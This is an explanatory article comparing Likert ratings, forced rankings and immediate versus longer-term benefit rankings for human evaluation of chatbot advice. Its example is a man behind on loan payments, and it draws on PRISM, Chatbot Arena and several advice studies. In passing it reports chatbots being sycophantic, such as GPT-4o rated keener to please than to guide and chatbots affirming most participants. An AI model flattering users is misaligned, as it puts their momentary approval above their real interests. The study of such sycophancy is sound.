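# Measuring human preference for AI responses with Likert ratings and separate rankings for immediate and longer-term benefit

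## Background: what a rating, a ranking and a time horizon ask of a person

In human evaluation of AI responses, people read what a chatbot wrote and judge how good it is. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, and developers use human judgments both to compare these models and to train them. An answer key can often replace human judgment for arithmetic or chemistry questions, but advice has no answer key, so researchers have to ask people. They can ask for a rating on a scale, a choice between two responses, or a ranking of a whole set. They can also specify what period the person should consider, since a response that pleases today may be of little use in three months.

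### One request, four replies

In an invented but ordinary case, a man writes to a chatbot that he has missed three loan payments, has a drawer full of unopened letters from the lender, and can't sleep. He asks how to stop worrying. In one reply he reads that money trouble happens to careful people too and that he should be gentle with himself this week. In another he reads that he should open the letters tonight, write down what he owes, and call the lender in the morning to ask for a lower monthly payment. Most people in his position would rather read the comforting reply. The plan is more likely to get him out of trouble, though it might not.

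A third reply could be long, starting with sympathy before reaching the same plan, and a fourth could scold him for letting things get worse. The four replies form a choice set, which is the group of responses that a rater sees and orders together. A rater is anyone who judges responses in a study. Each response has a source, which is the model, training method or group of people that produced it.

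The rater is sometimes the person with the problem and sometimes a stranger. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset in which participants typed their own prompts, up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the same participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. In other studies, a stranger reads the man's message and judges on his behalf, so the stranger has to work out what he would want as well as what would do him good.

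### Rating, choosing and ranking

A Likert rating is a judgment of one response on a numbered agreement scale, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It is named after the American social psychologist Rensis Likert, who used "scale" only for the combined score over a set of statements, though researchers now commonly use it for a single statement too. The rater reads a statement such as "This response would help the person deal with the problem", looks at one reply, and picks a number. Each statement covers one criterion, such as clarity, truthfulness or potential harm. The rater doesn't have to compare replies, so she can give the plan and the long reply a 6 each, or give all four replies a 2 if she thinks they are all poor.

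In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses, such as a comforting reply and a plan, and picks the better one. She doesn't have to decide what a rating of 5 means. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the method a mathematical theory in 1927. Some versions let the rater decline to choose. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users talk to two models at once and vote for one of them, also lets users choose a tie or "both bad". Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) excluded those verdicts from their analysis of the site's votes in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*.

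A forced ranking orders all the responses from best to worst, with no ties allowed. One ranking also gives the rater's preference within every pair of responses, which means six pairs for four responses and fifteen for six. If raters instead judge each pair separately, their choices can be inconsistent: they might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A ranking can't contain such a cycle. It also always puts one response first, even if the rater would have given them all the same low Likert rating.

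A plain ranking doesn't specify the period over which to judge benefit. The researcher sets this period, called the time horizon, by telling the rater to consider benefit either now or over the following weeks and months. For an immediate-preference ranking, the rater orders the responses by how much the man would want to receive them now. For a longer-term ranking, she orders the same responses by how much she expects them to benefit him later. Some researchers replace the immediate question with a broader one, asking which response is best overall. That wording names no period, so a rater may already be considering longer-term benefit when she answers.

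To rank for the longer term, she has to guess in turn whether he would do what the reply proposes, whether he would keep it up, whether the lender would agree and, if so, how he would be by the summer. A longer-term ranking is therefore a prediction, and it stays in the data unchanged even if the lender refuses. When the rater is a stranger, the immediate ranking is also a guess, about what another person wants, but there is less to guess.

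Here is what one rater might produce for the loan case. The figures are made up.

| Reply | Warm and respectful (1–7) | Likely to help (1–7) | Could do harm (1–7) | Rank: wants it now | Rank: benefit later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Plan | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Long, sympathy then plan | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Scolding | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The plan and the long reply have the same ratings for help and harm, but she ranks them differently. She puts the long reply above the plan for tonight and the plan first for later, perhaps because he is more likely to act on something short. The comforting reply drops from first for tonight to third for later, although its text and her ratings of it haven't changed. She ranks the scolding reply below the comforting one for later benefit, even though she rated it higher for help. To rank the replies, she had to weigh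 help against harm and tone, and the ratings alone don't show what weights she used.

### Hiding the source, and showing every source to every rater

Blinding means hiding from the rater who or what wrote a response. A rater who knows that a chatbot wrote a plan and a nurse wrote a comforting reply may rate them based on opinions about chatbots and nurses. Researchers therefore remove the labels and shuffle the order of the replies.

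Researchers can test whether a label changes the verdict by hiding it from some raters. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), participants ranked three pieces of advice on a money problem that was new to them, one in the style of an AI, one in the style of an expert and one in the style of an online community. Only some of them saw source labels. The expert style came first for 47.4% of all participants and for 47.8% of those without labels. The researchers found no evidence that the ranking varied with the labelling, since differences at least as large as the ones they saw would turn up about 15 times in 100 if labels made no difference (p = .155). Only 7.0% of participants reported that the displayed source had influenced them. The labels therefore seem to have mattered little here, though testing this required a group that ranked without them. Hiding the labels does not hide the style, so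 a rater who thinks she recognises a chatbot's prose can still judge the reply more harshly or more favourably because of it.

In a within-participant design, each rater judges every source. If each source has its own group of raters instead, differences in how people use the scale can distort the comparison. Suppose a generous rater would give the comforting reply a 6 and the plan a 7, and a strict one would give them a 3 and a 4. Both think the plan is one point better. If the generous rater sees only the comforting reply and the strict rater sees only the plan, the comforting reply scores higher, 6 to 4. With hundreds of raters assigned at random, these differences tend to even out, but a within-participant design removes them directly because each rater's habits apply to all the replies alike. Chen and colleagues rely on the same logic when they compare answers within a single PRISM conversation,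 where the prompt and the participant are constant.

A forced ranking requires one person to see the whole choice set, because that person has to put all the options in order.

### What kind of number comes out

Ratings and rankings are both recorded as small whole numbers, but those numbers can carry different information. The usual terms for the difference go back to Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only the order, so the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 could be replaced with 1, 2, 10, 50 without losing any information. An interval scale also requires a procedure for establishing that two differences are equal. Stevens's example is temperature. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal after conversion to Fahrenheit (50, 68, 86). An interval scale has no natural zero, so 20 degrees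 Celsius is not twice as warm as 10.

A forced ranking is ordinal, so it gives the order of the responses but not how much better one is than another. The top two may be nearly equal in quality, or the second may be very bad. Likert ratings may also be only ordinal. The numbers on the screen are evenly spaced, but nothing in the procedure establishes that raters see the step from 3 to 4 as being as large as the step from 6 to 7.

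This matters when someone averages the ratings. Say three other raters score how much two of the replies would help. The comforting reply gets 7, 4 and 4, and the plan gets 5, 5 and 6, so the plan leads with an average of 5.33 to 5.0. Now suppose the step up to "strongly agree" is much bigger than the other steps, and code that answer as 10 instead of 7. The order of the answers stays the same, but the comforting reply now averages 6.0 and beats the plan. The plan has the higher median (middle score) under either coding, 5 to 4.

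Stevens held that most of the scales psychologists use are ordinal and, strictly speaking, shouldn't be averaged. He didn't want to ban averaging, because it often leads to fruitful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between points on the scale are unequal. The answers don't directly show how unequal the steps are, so a careful analyst at least checks whether the conclusion holds when the answers are coded with different numbers.

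### Why the choice of question matters

Li and colleagues describe the main uses of such human judgments, which are training models and comparing finished ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many pairwise comparisons and use them to train a separate program, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher with the reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected responses. To compare finished models, researchers have people rate single responses, or they turn votes between pairs into Elo ratings, the scoring system used in chess.

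Most of this data consists only of labels, A or B, which don't show whether the plan won because it was useful or because it was long. To find the reasons behind the Chatbot Arena votes, Li and colleagues had to score the responses on 29 properties, mostly using another language model, and estimate statistically how much each property had mattered.

The wording of the question therefore determines what counts as better. If raters pick the reply that the man would like to read tonight, the comforting one wins, and a model trained on enough of these choices will learn to comfort. If they pick the one that would leave him better off in the spring, the plan probably wins, and the model learns to favour that kind of reply instead. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* that ordinary feedback favours immediate benefit because people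 give it when they read the reply, whereas they judge advice by what it does for them over time.

What people say they value in AI responses can be an incomplete guide to how they rate them, even when neither question involves a time horizon. PRISM participants first stated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how important it was to them that an AI's responses be factual, safe, creative and so on. The analysis by Chen and colleagues covers seven such qualities. Participants then rated responses. Features the survey hadn't mentioned, such as length, formatting and the language of refusal, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures meant to capture the seven qualities. These are only associations, in data from late 2023. The stated priorities were still informative, since people who rated a quality as important tended to favour models that other participants perceived as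 strong on it.

### Four views of what to ask

Researchers can disagree about what to ask a rater to do. Some would have her rate each response separately on each criterion, because only ratings show what is right or wrong with a response and whether it is any good at all. Others would have her rank the responses without ties, because she then has to decide which one is better even when a response's qualities conflict. A third approach asks more of the rater by collecting both ratings and two separate rankings. Kumar, Vold and colleagues ask for one ranking by immediate benefit and one by longer-term benefit, while Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, ask for one by overall quality and one by longer-term impact. Sceptics would trust none of these judgments until somebody has measured what happened to the people who took the advice.

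## The case for rating each response on its own

Ratings can show that every response in a set is bad, which a ranking can't. If all four replies to the man with the loan told him to leave the lender's letters unopened, a ranking would still put one of them first.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues collected replies to 20 recent posts on r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, three of them compared the top-voted comment, a comment at the 90th percentile of votes, and a reply by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When they ranked the replies (3 for best, 1 for worst), GPT-4o averaged 2.72, the top comments 1.88 and the 90th-percentile comments 1.40. These rankings don't show whether the 90th-percentile comments were bad or only worse than the alternatives. On seven-point scales, the three judges rated those comments mediocre, with averages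 of 4.07 for likely effectiveness and 3.70 for being clear and thorough, close to the neutral midpoint of 4.

Ratings also separate qualities that a single ranking combines. GPT-4o ranked first and averaged above 5.9 on the five favourable statements, but raters also found it the most eager to please, with an average of 5.03 on the statement that the reply seemed keener to please than to guide. The ranking alone does not show that second result.

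The same goes for harm, since a rater might rank the plan first and still worry that calling the lender could go badly. In the second study by Kumar, Vold and colleagues, the model that beat its baseline most clearly on longer-term help also received higher harm ratings.

Ratings are more practical than rankings when researchers want to add a new reply later. A reply's rank depends on the others in the set, so with rankings, raters have to see the whole set again. With ratings, they can score only the new reply. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues did something similar when 49 new raters scored edited versions of GPT-4o replies and top Reddit comments. The researchers plotted the unedited replies' scores from their first study alongside the new ones, but warned against formal comparison. The unedited GPT-4o replies had originally appeared next to weaker competitors, which may have raised their scores.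 People compare replies even when asked about one at a time, so old ratings are only roughly comparable with new ones. It is safer to have the new raters score an old reply too. Kumar, Vold and colleagues included the same baseline model in both of their studies, but they still don't compare scores directly across the two.

### The six statements in the CHI study

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues asked raters how far they agreed with six statements about each reply.

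| Criterion | Statement | What it can detect | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | The response "is likely to be effective" | Advice that sounds good but wouldn't work | High |
| Clear and thorough | It is clear and "thoroughly addresses the problem" | Vague or half-finished advice | High |
| Supportive | It is "supportive and respectful of the recipient" | Scolding or contempt | High |
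| Tailored | It fits the recipient's "unique situation or needs" | Stock advice that would suit anyone | High |
| Pleasing over objective | It "feels more focused on pleasing the individual than offering objective guidance" | Flattery and easy agreement | Low |
| Would seek advice again | With a different self-discipline problem, "I would seek advice from this commenter" | Distrust that the other statements miss | High |

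The researchers had a reason for each Likert item. People are more likely to act on advice they expect to work. Clear advice is easier to understand, and thorough advice helps them plan. A respectful tone lowers people's resistance to being told what to do, and they are more likely to stick to advice that fits their situation. Trying too hard to please people damages their trust, and someone struggling with self-discipline needs objective guidance. Wanting to return to the same adviser is a proxy for trust and perceived quality. Most of these reasons concern whether the person will take the advice, and fewer concern whether it is right.

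Agreement with the "pleasing over objective" statement counts against the reply. Researchers usually reverse the score for such a statement by subtracting it from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues write that raters scored the language models higher on each of the six dimensions, and they offer this as evidence of better advice, but a higher score on the pleasing statement is evidence of worse advice.

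### The five statements in the later studies

Kumar, Vold and colleagues used a different set.

| Criterion | Statement, in substance | What it can detect | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone fit | The response strikes the right balance of comfort, validation, challenge and directness | Comfort for someone who needs a push, or the reverse | High |
| Situation understanding | It addresses the specific facts and the underlying problem | Generic advice, or a misreading of the post | High |
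| Truth and accountability | It is honest about risks, responsibilities and trade-offs, even when that is uncomfortable | Excuses and missing warnings | High |
| Potential harm | Following it could leave the person worse off emotionally, practically, physically or in their relationships | Danger in an otherwise attractive reply | Low |
| Unnecessary bloat | It "says more than it needs to", which makes the advice harder to follow | Padding | Low |

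For potential harm and unnecessary bloat, lower ratings are better. Tone fit differs from the CHI study's "supportive", and the difference matters in the loan case. The comforting reply gets a 7 for support whatever the man needs, but it gets a 7 for tone fit only if he needs comfort. A blunt reply can also get a 7 for tone fit if he needs bluntness.

Each set of statements has gaps. The CHI study has no statement about harm and acknowledges that it didn't assess safety directly. It also has none about excess length, although in the second study human-seeded comments averaged 317 words after a language model edited them, compared with 113 for the originals. A rater might even reward the extra words as thoroughness. "Clear and thorough" also combines two qualities, so a rater has to decide which one to rate when a reply is short and clear but incomplete. Kumar, Vold and colleagues have no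 statement that directly addresses whether the advice would work, and leave that to the longer-term ranking.

Their ratings did help to locate a failure. In the first of their two studies, 178 raters compared an open language model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, with three versions of it trained to imitate human replies to people seeking advice. The imitations did badly in the rankings. On the seven-point scales, they scored about 1.9 to 2.0 points lower than the original model for tone fit, 1.5 to 1.7 lower for understanding and 1.5 to 1.6 lower for truth and accountability. Their harm ratings were 1.1 to 1.2 points higher. Bloat ratings differed by at most a quarter of a point, so length was a small part of what raters disliked. A developer could not have learned this from the rankings. The researchers point out that the ratings don't show which words or suggestions caused the trouble.

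### A slider instead of seven points

A seven-point scale is coarse, so a rater who finds the plan slightly better than the long reply may still have to give both a 6. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which Chen and colleagues later reanalysed, used a slider instead. Its 1,500 participants judged responses from 21 language models by placing each one on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people wouldn't anchor on it.

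Kirk and colleagues wanted to encourage subjective judgments and to record how strong a preference was. If one participant scores two responses 90 and 10, and another scores them 52 and 50, both rank the responses in the same order, but the first has a much stronger preference. They also point out that a researcher can turn scores into a ranking but not a ranking into scores.

The slider also permits near-ties. To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues converted the scores into wins and losses, with a tie threshold of 5 points. One step on a seven-point scale covers about 16 points of the slider, so they counted differences that a Likert rating would usually miss. People probably can't place a slider that precisely. Kirk and colleagues concede that the task is more demanding and adds noise, and that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

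People also may not use the full range of a finer scale. After each conversation, PRISM participants rated their favourite model's opening response on separate qualities, such as how well written it was, and those scores bunched towards 100. Some bunching was inevitable because they were rating the response they had already liked best, but it still makes it hard to tell one quality from another.

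### Do home-made statements measure what they name?

All of this depends on the statements measuring what their names suggest, which psychologists call validity. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they found no validated questionnaire for everyday advice on self-discipline, so they wrote their own statements, drawing on research into advice-giving, behaviour change and supportive communication. They say the statements have good face validity, meaning that the statements appear to measure the right things. They treat the statements as "explanatory facets" that help explain why raters preferred one reply to another, not as separate tests of hypotheses.

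That reply is partly reasonable. If the rankings decide which source did better, a badly worded rating statement can't change the winner. But explaining why a source won requires valid ratings. If raters give a 6 for everything to any reply they like, then "it won because it was tailored" only repeats that they liked it. The researchers also present rating results as findings in their abstract, though they measured each quality with a single statement. They report that language models did better on effectiveness, warmth and willingness to seek advice again, and that GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

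The check on 20 posts illustrates the difficulty. GPT-4o scored highest and the 90th-percentile comment lowest on all six statements, including the reversed one about pleasing. A rater who liked GPT-4o overall should have given it a low score on that statement, so general liking can't explain the whole pattern. A tendency to agree more strongly with any statement about a fuller reply could explain it.

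Using several statements per criterion helps with this. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with either a chatbot or another person, and measured perceived sycophancy with four statements. Two were about the adviser agreeing with or reassuring the participant, and two were about the adviser contradicting or disagreeing with them. The researchers reversed the scores on the last two and averaged all four. Someone who answers 6 to everything gets scores of 6, 6, 2 and 2, an average of 4, so the habit of agreeing cancels out.

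Several statements also make it possible to test one kind of reliability, the consistency of a measure. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for *k* statements with an average correlation of *r* between them,

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Four statements with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.8, and two give 0.67. Alpha can't be calculated for "tailored" or "potential harm" because each has only one statement, which leaves no correlations to average. Researchers could still test those criteria by asking the same rater again a week later or by checking whether different raters agree about the same reply.

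Factor analysis is used to find a smaller number of underlying dimensions that could produce the correlations among all the statements. If the six CHI statements all followed one dimension, their results would be nearly redundant. If pleasing formed its own dimension, there would be good reason to report it separately.

New questionnaires can do badly on these tests. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) includes a questionnaire for describing conversational agents. In its second experiment, alpha was .96 for agreeableness but only .22 for assertiveness, so ratings of the assertiveness statements were only weakly correlated. The researchers also found no stable factor structure, and they advise caution even about the high values. Statements can be consistent with one another without measuring the separate traits they were written to measure.

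Neither test shows whether ratings correspond to anything outside the questionnaire, but Maier and colleagues could check this. Participants rated the chatbot as more sycophantic than human advisers, and the transcripts support this. A language model coded 87% of the chatbot advisers as affirming what the participant was doing, compared with 47% of the humans. Participants also rated the chatbot's advice as far more convincing, by 0.91 standard deviations, but these ratings were no guide to how much money they then gave. Out of a possible £97, they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot and £28.30 after talking to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratings may still have been accurate, because the two kinds of adviser suggested nearly the same sums when they suggested any.

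### Why the five human ratings stay separate

Kumar, Vold and colleagues kept the five human ratings separate instead of reversing harm and bloat and averaging all five into one quality score. In the preregistration for their first study, a public plan filed in advance, they had specified a separate analysis for each criterion and predicted that imitation would improve all five. They argue that an average would weight distinct properties of advice in a way they had not registered.

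An equal average still makes a value judgment, because it counts one point of harm the same as one point of bloat. Two more invented replies to the man with the loan show how the weights can change the result. One is warm and brief and tells him to take out a payday loan. It gets 7 for tone fit, 6 for understanding, 5 for truth, 6 for harm and 1 for bloat. The other is safe but rambling, and gets 5, 6, 6, 1 and 6. After the harm and bloat scores are reversed, the payday-loan reply averages 5.4 and the safe one 5.2. If harm counts double, the safe reply wins by 5.5 to 4.8, so a researcher who sets the weights after seeing the ratings can choose which reply wins.

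An average can also hide a trade-off. For the model in the second study that gained on longer-term help, the mean of the five differences from the baseline is almost exactly zero, because the rise in perceived harm offsets the gain in truth and accountability.

The researchers do average the five when language models supply the ratings, since training needs a single number. Their objection to averaging the human ratings would also be much weaker if the plan had specified the weights from the start. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues suggest registering either a composite or a smaller set of main outcomes in future work. Testing six statements separately makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance, and a strict correction for that makes real differences harder to detect. Registering the weights would stop anyone from adjusting them to suit the results, but someone would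 still have to justify how much a point of harm should count.

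## The case for forcing a ranking

With a forced ranking, the rater decides for herself how much harm should count against honesty or kindness. Suppose one new reply to the man with the loan is honest but blunt, and another is kind but leaves out the risk that the lender will take him to court. Two raters could give identical ratings, with the blunt reply getting a 7 for honesty and a 3 for tone and the kind reply a 3 and a 7, and still disagree about which one he should get. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues make this point when they introduce their ranking task, writing that "Likert items capture specific qualities but not overall trade-offs and preferences."

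Such trade-offs are fairly common. For *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report by the online research recruitment company Prolific, participants talked to two unnamed models, compared them on four qualities, such as task performance and trust, and picked an overall winner. In about 17% of 48,864 decisive votes, the participant chose a model they had judged worse on at least one quality. Without the overall vote, a researcher would have had to guess which qualities mattered more to that participant. In another 42% of votes, one model won on all four qualities, or on three with a tie on the fourth, so the overall vote added little.

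### Ties, private scales and general impressions

Good responses bunch near the top of a rating scale. If a developer improves all four replies until the rater gives three of them the maximum score of 7 and the other a 6, she may well have a favourite among the three, but her ratings no longer show it. A ranking still separates them, however good they all are.

People also use the same scale differently. Suppose two raters each give the plan a 5 and the comforting reply a 4, and a third gives the plan a 2 and the comforting reply a 7. The comforting reply wins on average, 5 to 4, although two of the three raters prefer the plan. The third rater may care more than the others, or she may just like extreme numbers. Showing every reply to every rater doesn't solve this, because raters differ in how widely they spread their scores as well as in how generous they are. Ranking gives each rater the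 same influence, but if the third rater does care more, that information is lost.

Even one person can use a scale inconsistently. *You are an expert annotator* (2024), a study of how to label the strength of emotions in text, notes that raters may reinterpret a range of values after seeing more examples. On a seven-point scale, a rater who gives the first reply a 6 and then reads three much better ones can only give all three a 7. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers score how positive or negative English words and phrases were on a nine-point scale, and showed 180 of the terms to the same worker twice, minutes to days apart. In 37% of cases the worker changed the score, by an average of 1.27 points.

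Ratings on separate criteria may also reflect one general impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. A rater who likes the comforting reply might give it a 6 for understanding the situation, even though it never mentions the unopened letters. In the HUMAINE data, a single statistical factor accounts for 65% of the variation across the four separate verdicts and the overall one. Prolific interprets this as a halo effect, though a model that performs the task better may also be more trustworthy. Those participants were comparing models, so comparison doesn't remove the effect. But if raters mostly record an overall preference, it makes sense to ask for it directly.

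### Could people state their own weights?

A researcher who wants to avoid ranking might ask raters beforehand how much they care about qualities such as honesty and tone, then use each rater's answers to weight that rater's ratings. This works only if raters know which qualities they reward when they rate responses.

In a related test, Chen and colleagues compared the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with the scores those people gave to 29,347 responses. They built a text measure for each of the seven qualities, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety and similarity to the prompt for helpfulness. Among answers to the same prompt, they estimated how many points each measure was worth and whether it was worth more to people who had called that quality important. On average, it was worth only 0.09 points more to those people on the 100-point scale, with a 95% interval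 from −0.08 to 0.25. By comparison, an answer one standard deviation longer (a typical difference in length) scored 5.56 points higher.

They also tried to predict which of two responses a participant would score higher in conversations held back from the analysis. A model with no information about the individual was right for 65.8% of pairs. Adding participants' stated priorities, in four different ways, changed accuracy by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points. Adding participants' written comments on other conversations, in which some had asked for shorter or longer answers, raised accuracy by 0.13 points. A better general model, still without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

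Part of the trouble is that importance ratings also cluster. The averages for helpfulness, factuality and fluency all fell between 86 and 90 out of 100, and 33 participants gave all seven qualities the same number. Another part is that most of the text measures corresponded weakly to the qualities that participants perceived. When the researchers replaced those measures with other participants' impressions of each model, stated priorities did matter, by about 0.9 points.

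Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but with a median of six conversations each, their past scores, like their stated priorities, were little help in predicting their next choice. The study doesn't directly test the weighting scheme, because participants rated the separate qualities only for the response they had liked best, but it does give researchers good reason to check stated weights before relying on them. When ranking, a rater can apply her weights without knowing what they are.

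### Getting distances out of comparisons

Many comparisons together can show how far apart two replies are, although a single ranking can't. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that a judge's impression of the same thing varies from one look to the next. If two handwriting specimens are nearly equal, she will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other, but she will hardly ever change her mind if they are far apart. The share of judgments that favour one specimen therefore indicates how far apart the two are.

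Thurstone's method, which doesn't let judges answer "equal", converts the share of comparisons an item wins into a distance on a scale. It assumes that impressions of each item follow a bell curve on that scale. In the simplest version, impressions of every item vary independently and by the same amount, and one standard deviation is the unit. A reply that wins 76% of comparisons is then one unit better than its rival, and one that wins 92% is two units better.

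The method allows a consistency check. If the plan is one unit above the long reply, and the long reply is one unit above the scolding one, raters should prefer the plan to the scolding reply about 92% of the time. If they prefer it far less often, a single scale doesn't describe their judgments. Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but he valued the method because it allows such checks.

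Thurstone's method has two limits that matter for advice. If the plan beats the scolding reply every time, the data show that the two are far apart but not how far. When judgments come from a group, Thurstone also had to assume that the group isn't split by prejudices for or against some feature. If half of all raters always want comfort and the other half always want a plan, each reply wins 50% of the time, and the calculation makes them look equally good to everyone.

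### Ratings against rankings in surveys

Survey researchers have compared ratings with rankings for decades, mostly in studies of personal values. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a methodological report on the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States, covers 973 parents and 13 qualities in a child. The survey randomly assigned people to one of the two formats. Some rated the importance of each quality on a five-point scale. The others picked the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of all.

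The two groups produced almost the same order. Both put honesty first and "acting like a child should" last, and the correlation between the two orders was .966, where 1 would mean they were identical. Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, drew on the same survey and also concluded that the formats ordered the values similarly for the whole sample, but that they differed in the underlying structure of individual differences.

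*The Measurement of Values for Children* shows how rankings and ratings can differ. Parents who ranked obedience and good manners high tended to rank curiosity and sound judgment low, yet ratings of the two groups of qualities were positively correlated, at .68. The paper attributes this correlation to some parents calling everything important. That is plausible, but parents can also want a child to be both obedient and curious, and a ranking makes this hard to express because putting one quality higher pushes another down.

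Parents' education, income, occupation, race and religion accounted for 44% of the variation in their preference for independence over obedience when they ranked, and 27% when they rated. This suggests that the rankings measured the preference with less error. The wider literature is divided. The same report cites an earlier study in which ratings had somewhat better predictive validity, and *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) claimed that ratings were more valid. The survey evidence suggests that either format may do for a researcher who only wants to know which chatbot people prefer on average, but the choice matters more when she wants to know how people differ.

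### When comparing is more accurate

Best-worst scaling is a shortened form of ranking in which a rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. With four items, those two choices determine the order within five of the six pairs, all but the middle two items. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested best-worst scaling against their nine-point scale on 3,207 words and phrases. They randomly split the answers from each method in half, ordered the terms using each half, and checked how well the two orders agreed.

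With the same total number of answers, the correlation between scores from two halves of the answers was .98 for best-worst scaling and .95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached .95 with 30% as many answers. The gap was much larger for difficult items. For 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was .79 for best-worst scaling and .17 for the rating scale.

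The comparison somewhat favors best-worst scaling, because the researchers counted choosing the best and worst of four terms as one answer, the same as giving a single score, and didn't measure the effort each took. Agreement between halves also doesn't show that either order is right. And four short phrases are much easier to read than four replies about a loan, so the savings may not carry over to AI responses.

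Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with 100 people each in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* Five of the tasks had correct answers, so they could check responses against the truth. They randomly assigned participants either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted mistakes.

| Task | Wrong when people compared | Wrong when people gave numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
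|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Kirk and colleagues argue that scores are more informative than rankings because a researcher can turn scores into a ranking. This is always possible, but the resulting order may contain more mistakes than one people give directly. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each and then subtracting.

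Comparisons can be more accurate than scores and still give worse estimates, because a comparison has only two possible outcomes and a score can take a hundred values. The researchers worked out that comparisons give better estimates when the error in a single comparison is low enough relative to the error in a single score, and that this threshold doesn't depend on how many judgments are collected. When they combined the answers of five people per method, comparison gave much better estimates of the distances between cities (an error of 0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had been about equally noisy, scoring was very slightly more accurate (0.350 against 0.358), although comparison still recovered the order better.

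They recommend that researchers try both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing, but advice has no known answers. Their most similar task was judging advertising taglines, where they could measure only how often people disagreed with each other. The rates were close, at 29% for comparing and 31% for scoring. They only had people compare pairs, so they didn't test whether people are as accurate when ordering four items at once.

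### Objections to ranking

A ranking has no zero point, so it can't show whether any reply is good in itself. Thurstone had to pick one specimen arbitrarily as the origin of his scale, and in the model that Shah and colleagues use, adding the same amount to every item's quality doesn't change the model's predictions. This doesn't matter to a developer who only has to choose between two models. A developer who has to decide whether either model is fit to give advice can include a reply of known quality in every choice set and see which replies rank above it, but someone still has to judge that reply on its own.

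Another objection is that one source can gain only if another loses. The ranks of four replies always add up to ten, so if one reply moves up from third to second, another has to move down, even if its text hasn't changed. In the second study by Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, raters ranked four edited replies to each post. When they ranked for overall quality, one version beat its competitors only about half the time because it was up against other good replies; the researchers describe all four as strong. The fixed sum also rules out ordinary factor analysis and other methods that treat each score as free to vary, so analysts need methods made for ranks. These limits don't make the order wrong, but the researcher has to report it as an order among these particular replies.

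Some raters are indifferent, and a forced ranking makes them invent a preference. If they choose at random, the two replies split their votes about evenly over many raters. But they might instead leave the replies in the order in which they appeared, which is another reason to shuffle them. An even split also looks the same whether everybody is indifferent or half the raters feel strongly each way. Prolific reports that people mostly agree on the winner when they pick one but differ in how readily they pick, and a rule against ties hides that difference. The 1980 survey allowed a compromise, in which parents singled out three qualities at each end and left the other seven tied in the middle.

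The order can also depend on which other responses are on the screen. A rater who slightly prefers the plan to the long reply might reverse her view if the set also includes a second, rambling version of the long reply, because the original now seems well organised. Thurstone described a similar contrast effect, in which one unusually fine specimen lowers the judge's opinion of the one beside it. He expected it to be slight for complicated things like handwriting. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues say they can't fully rule out contrast effects in their own studies. Separate ratings still involve some comparison, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out, since a rater who scores the word "good" still can't put it below "okay".

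Ranking also takes more effort as the number of responses grows, since ten replies make 45 pairs. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites an estimate that ranking takes three times as long as rating, while Shah and colleagues found that participants were faster at comparing items than rating them. These findings are compatible because comparing two items is quicker than sorting a long list. Most of the work in ranking AI responses is reading them. GPT-4o's replies in the second study by Kumar, Zhang and colleagues averaged 191 words before editing, so a rater would have to keep about 1,900 words in mind to rank ten of them. Researchers can avoid this by giving raters small, overlapping sets and combining the results. For best-worst scaling, Kiritchenko and Mohammad cite a guideline of 1.5 to 2 four-item sets per item, or 15 to 20 sets for ten replies.

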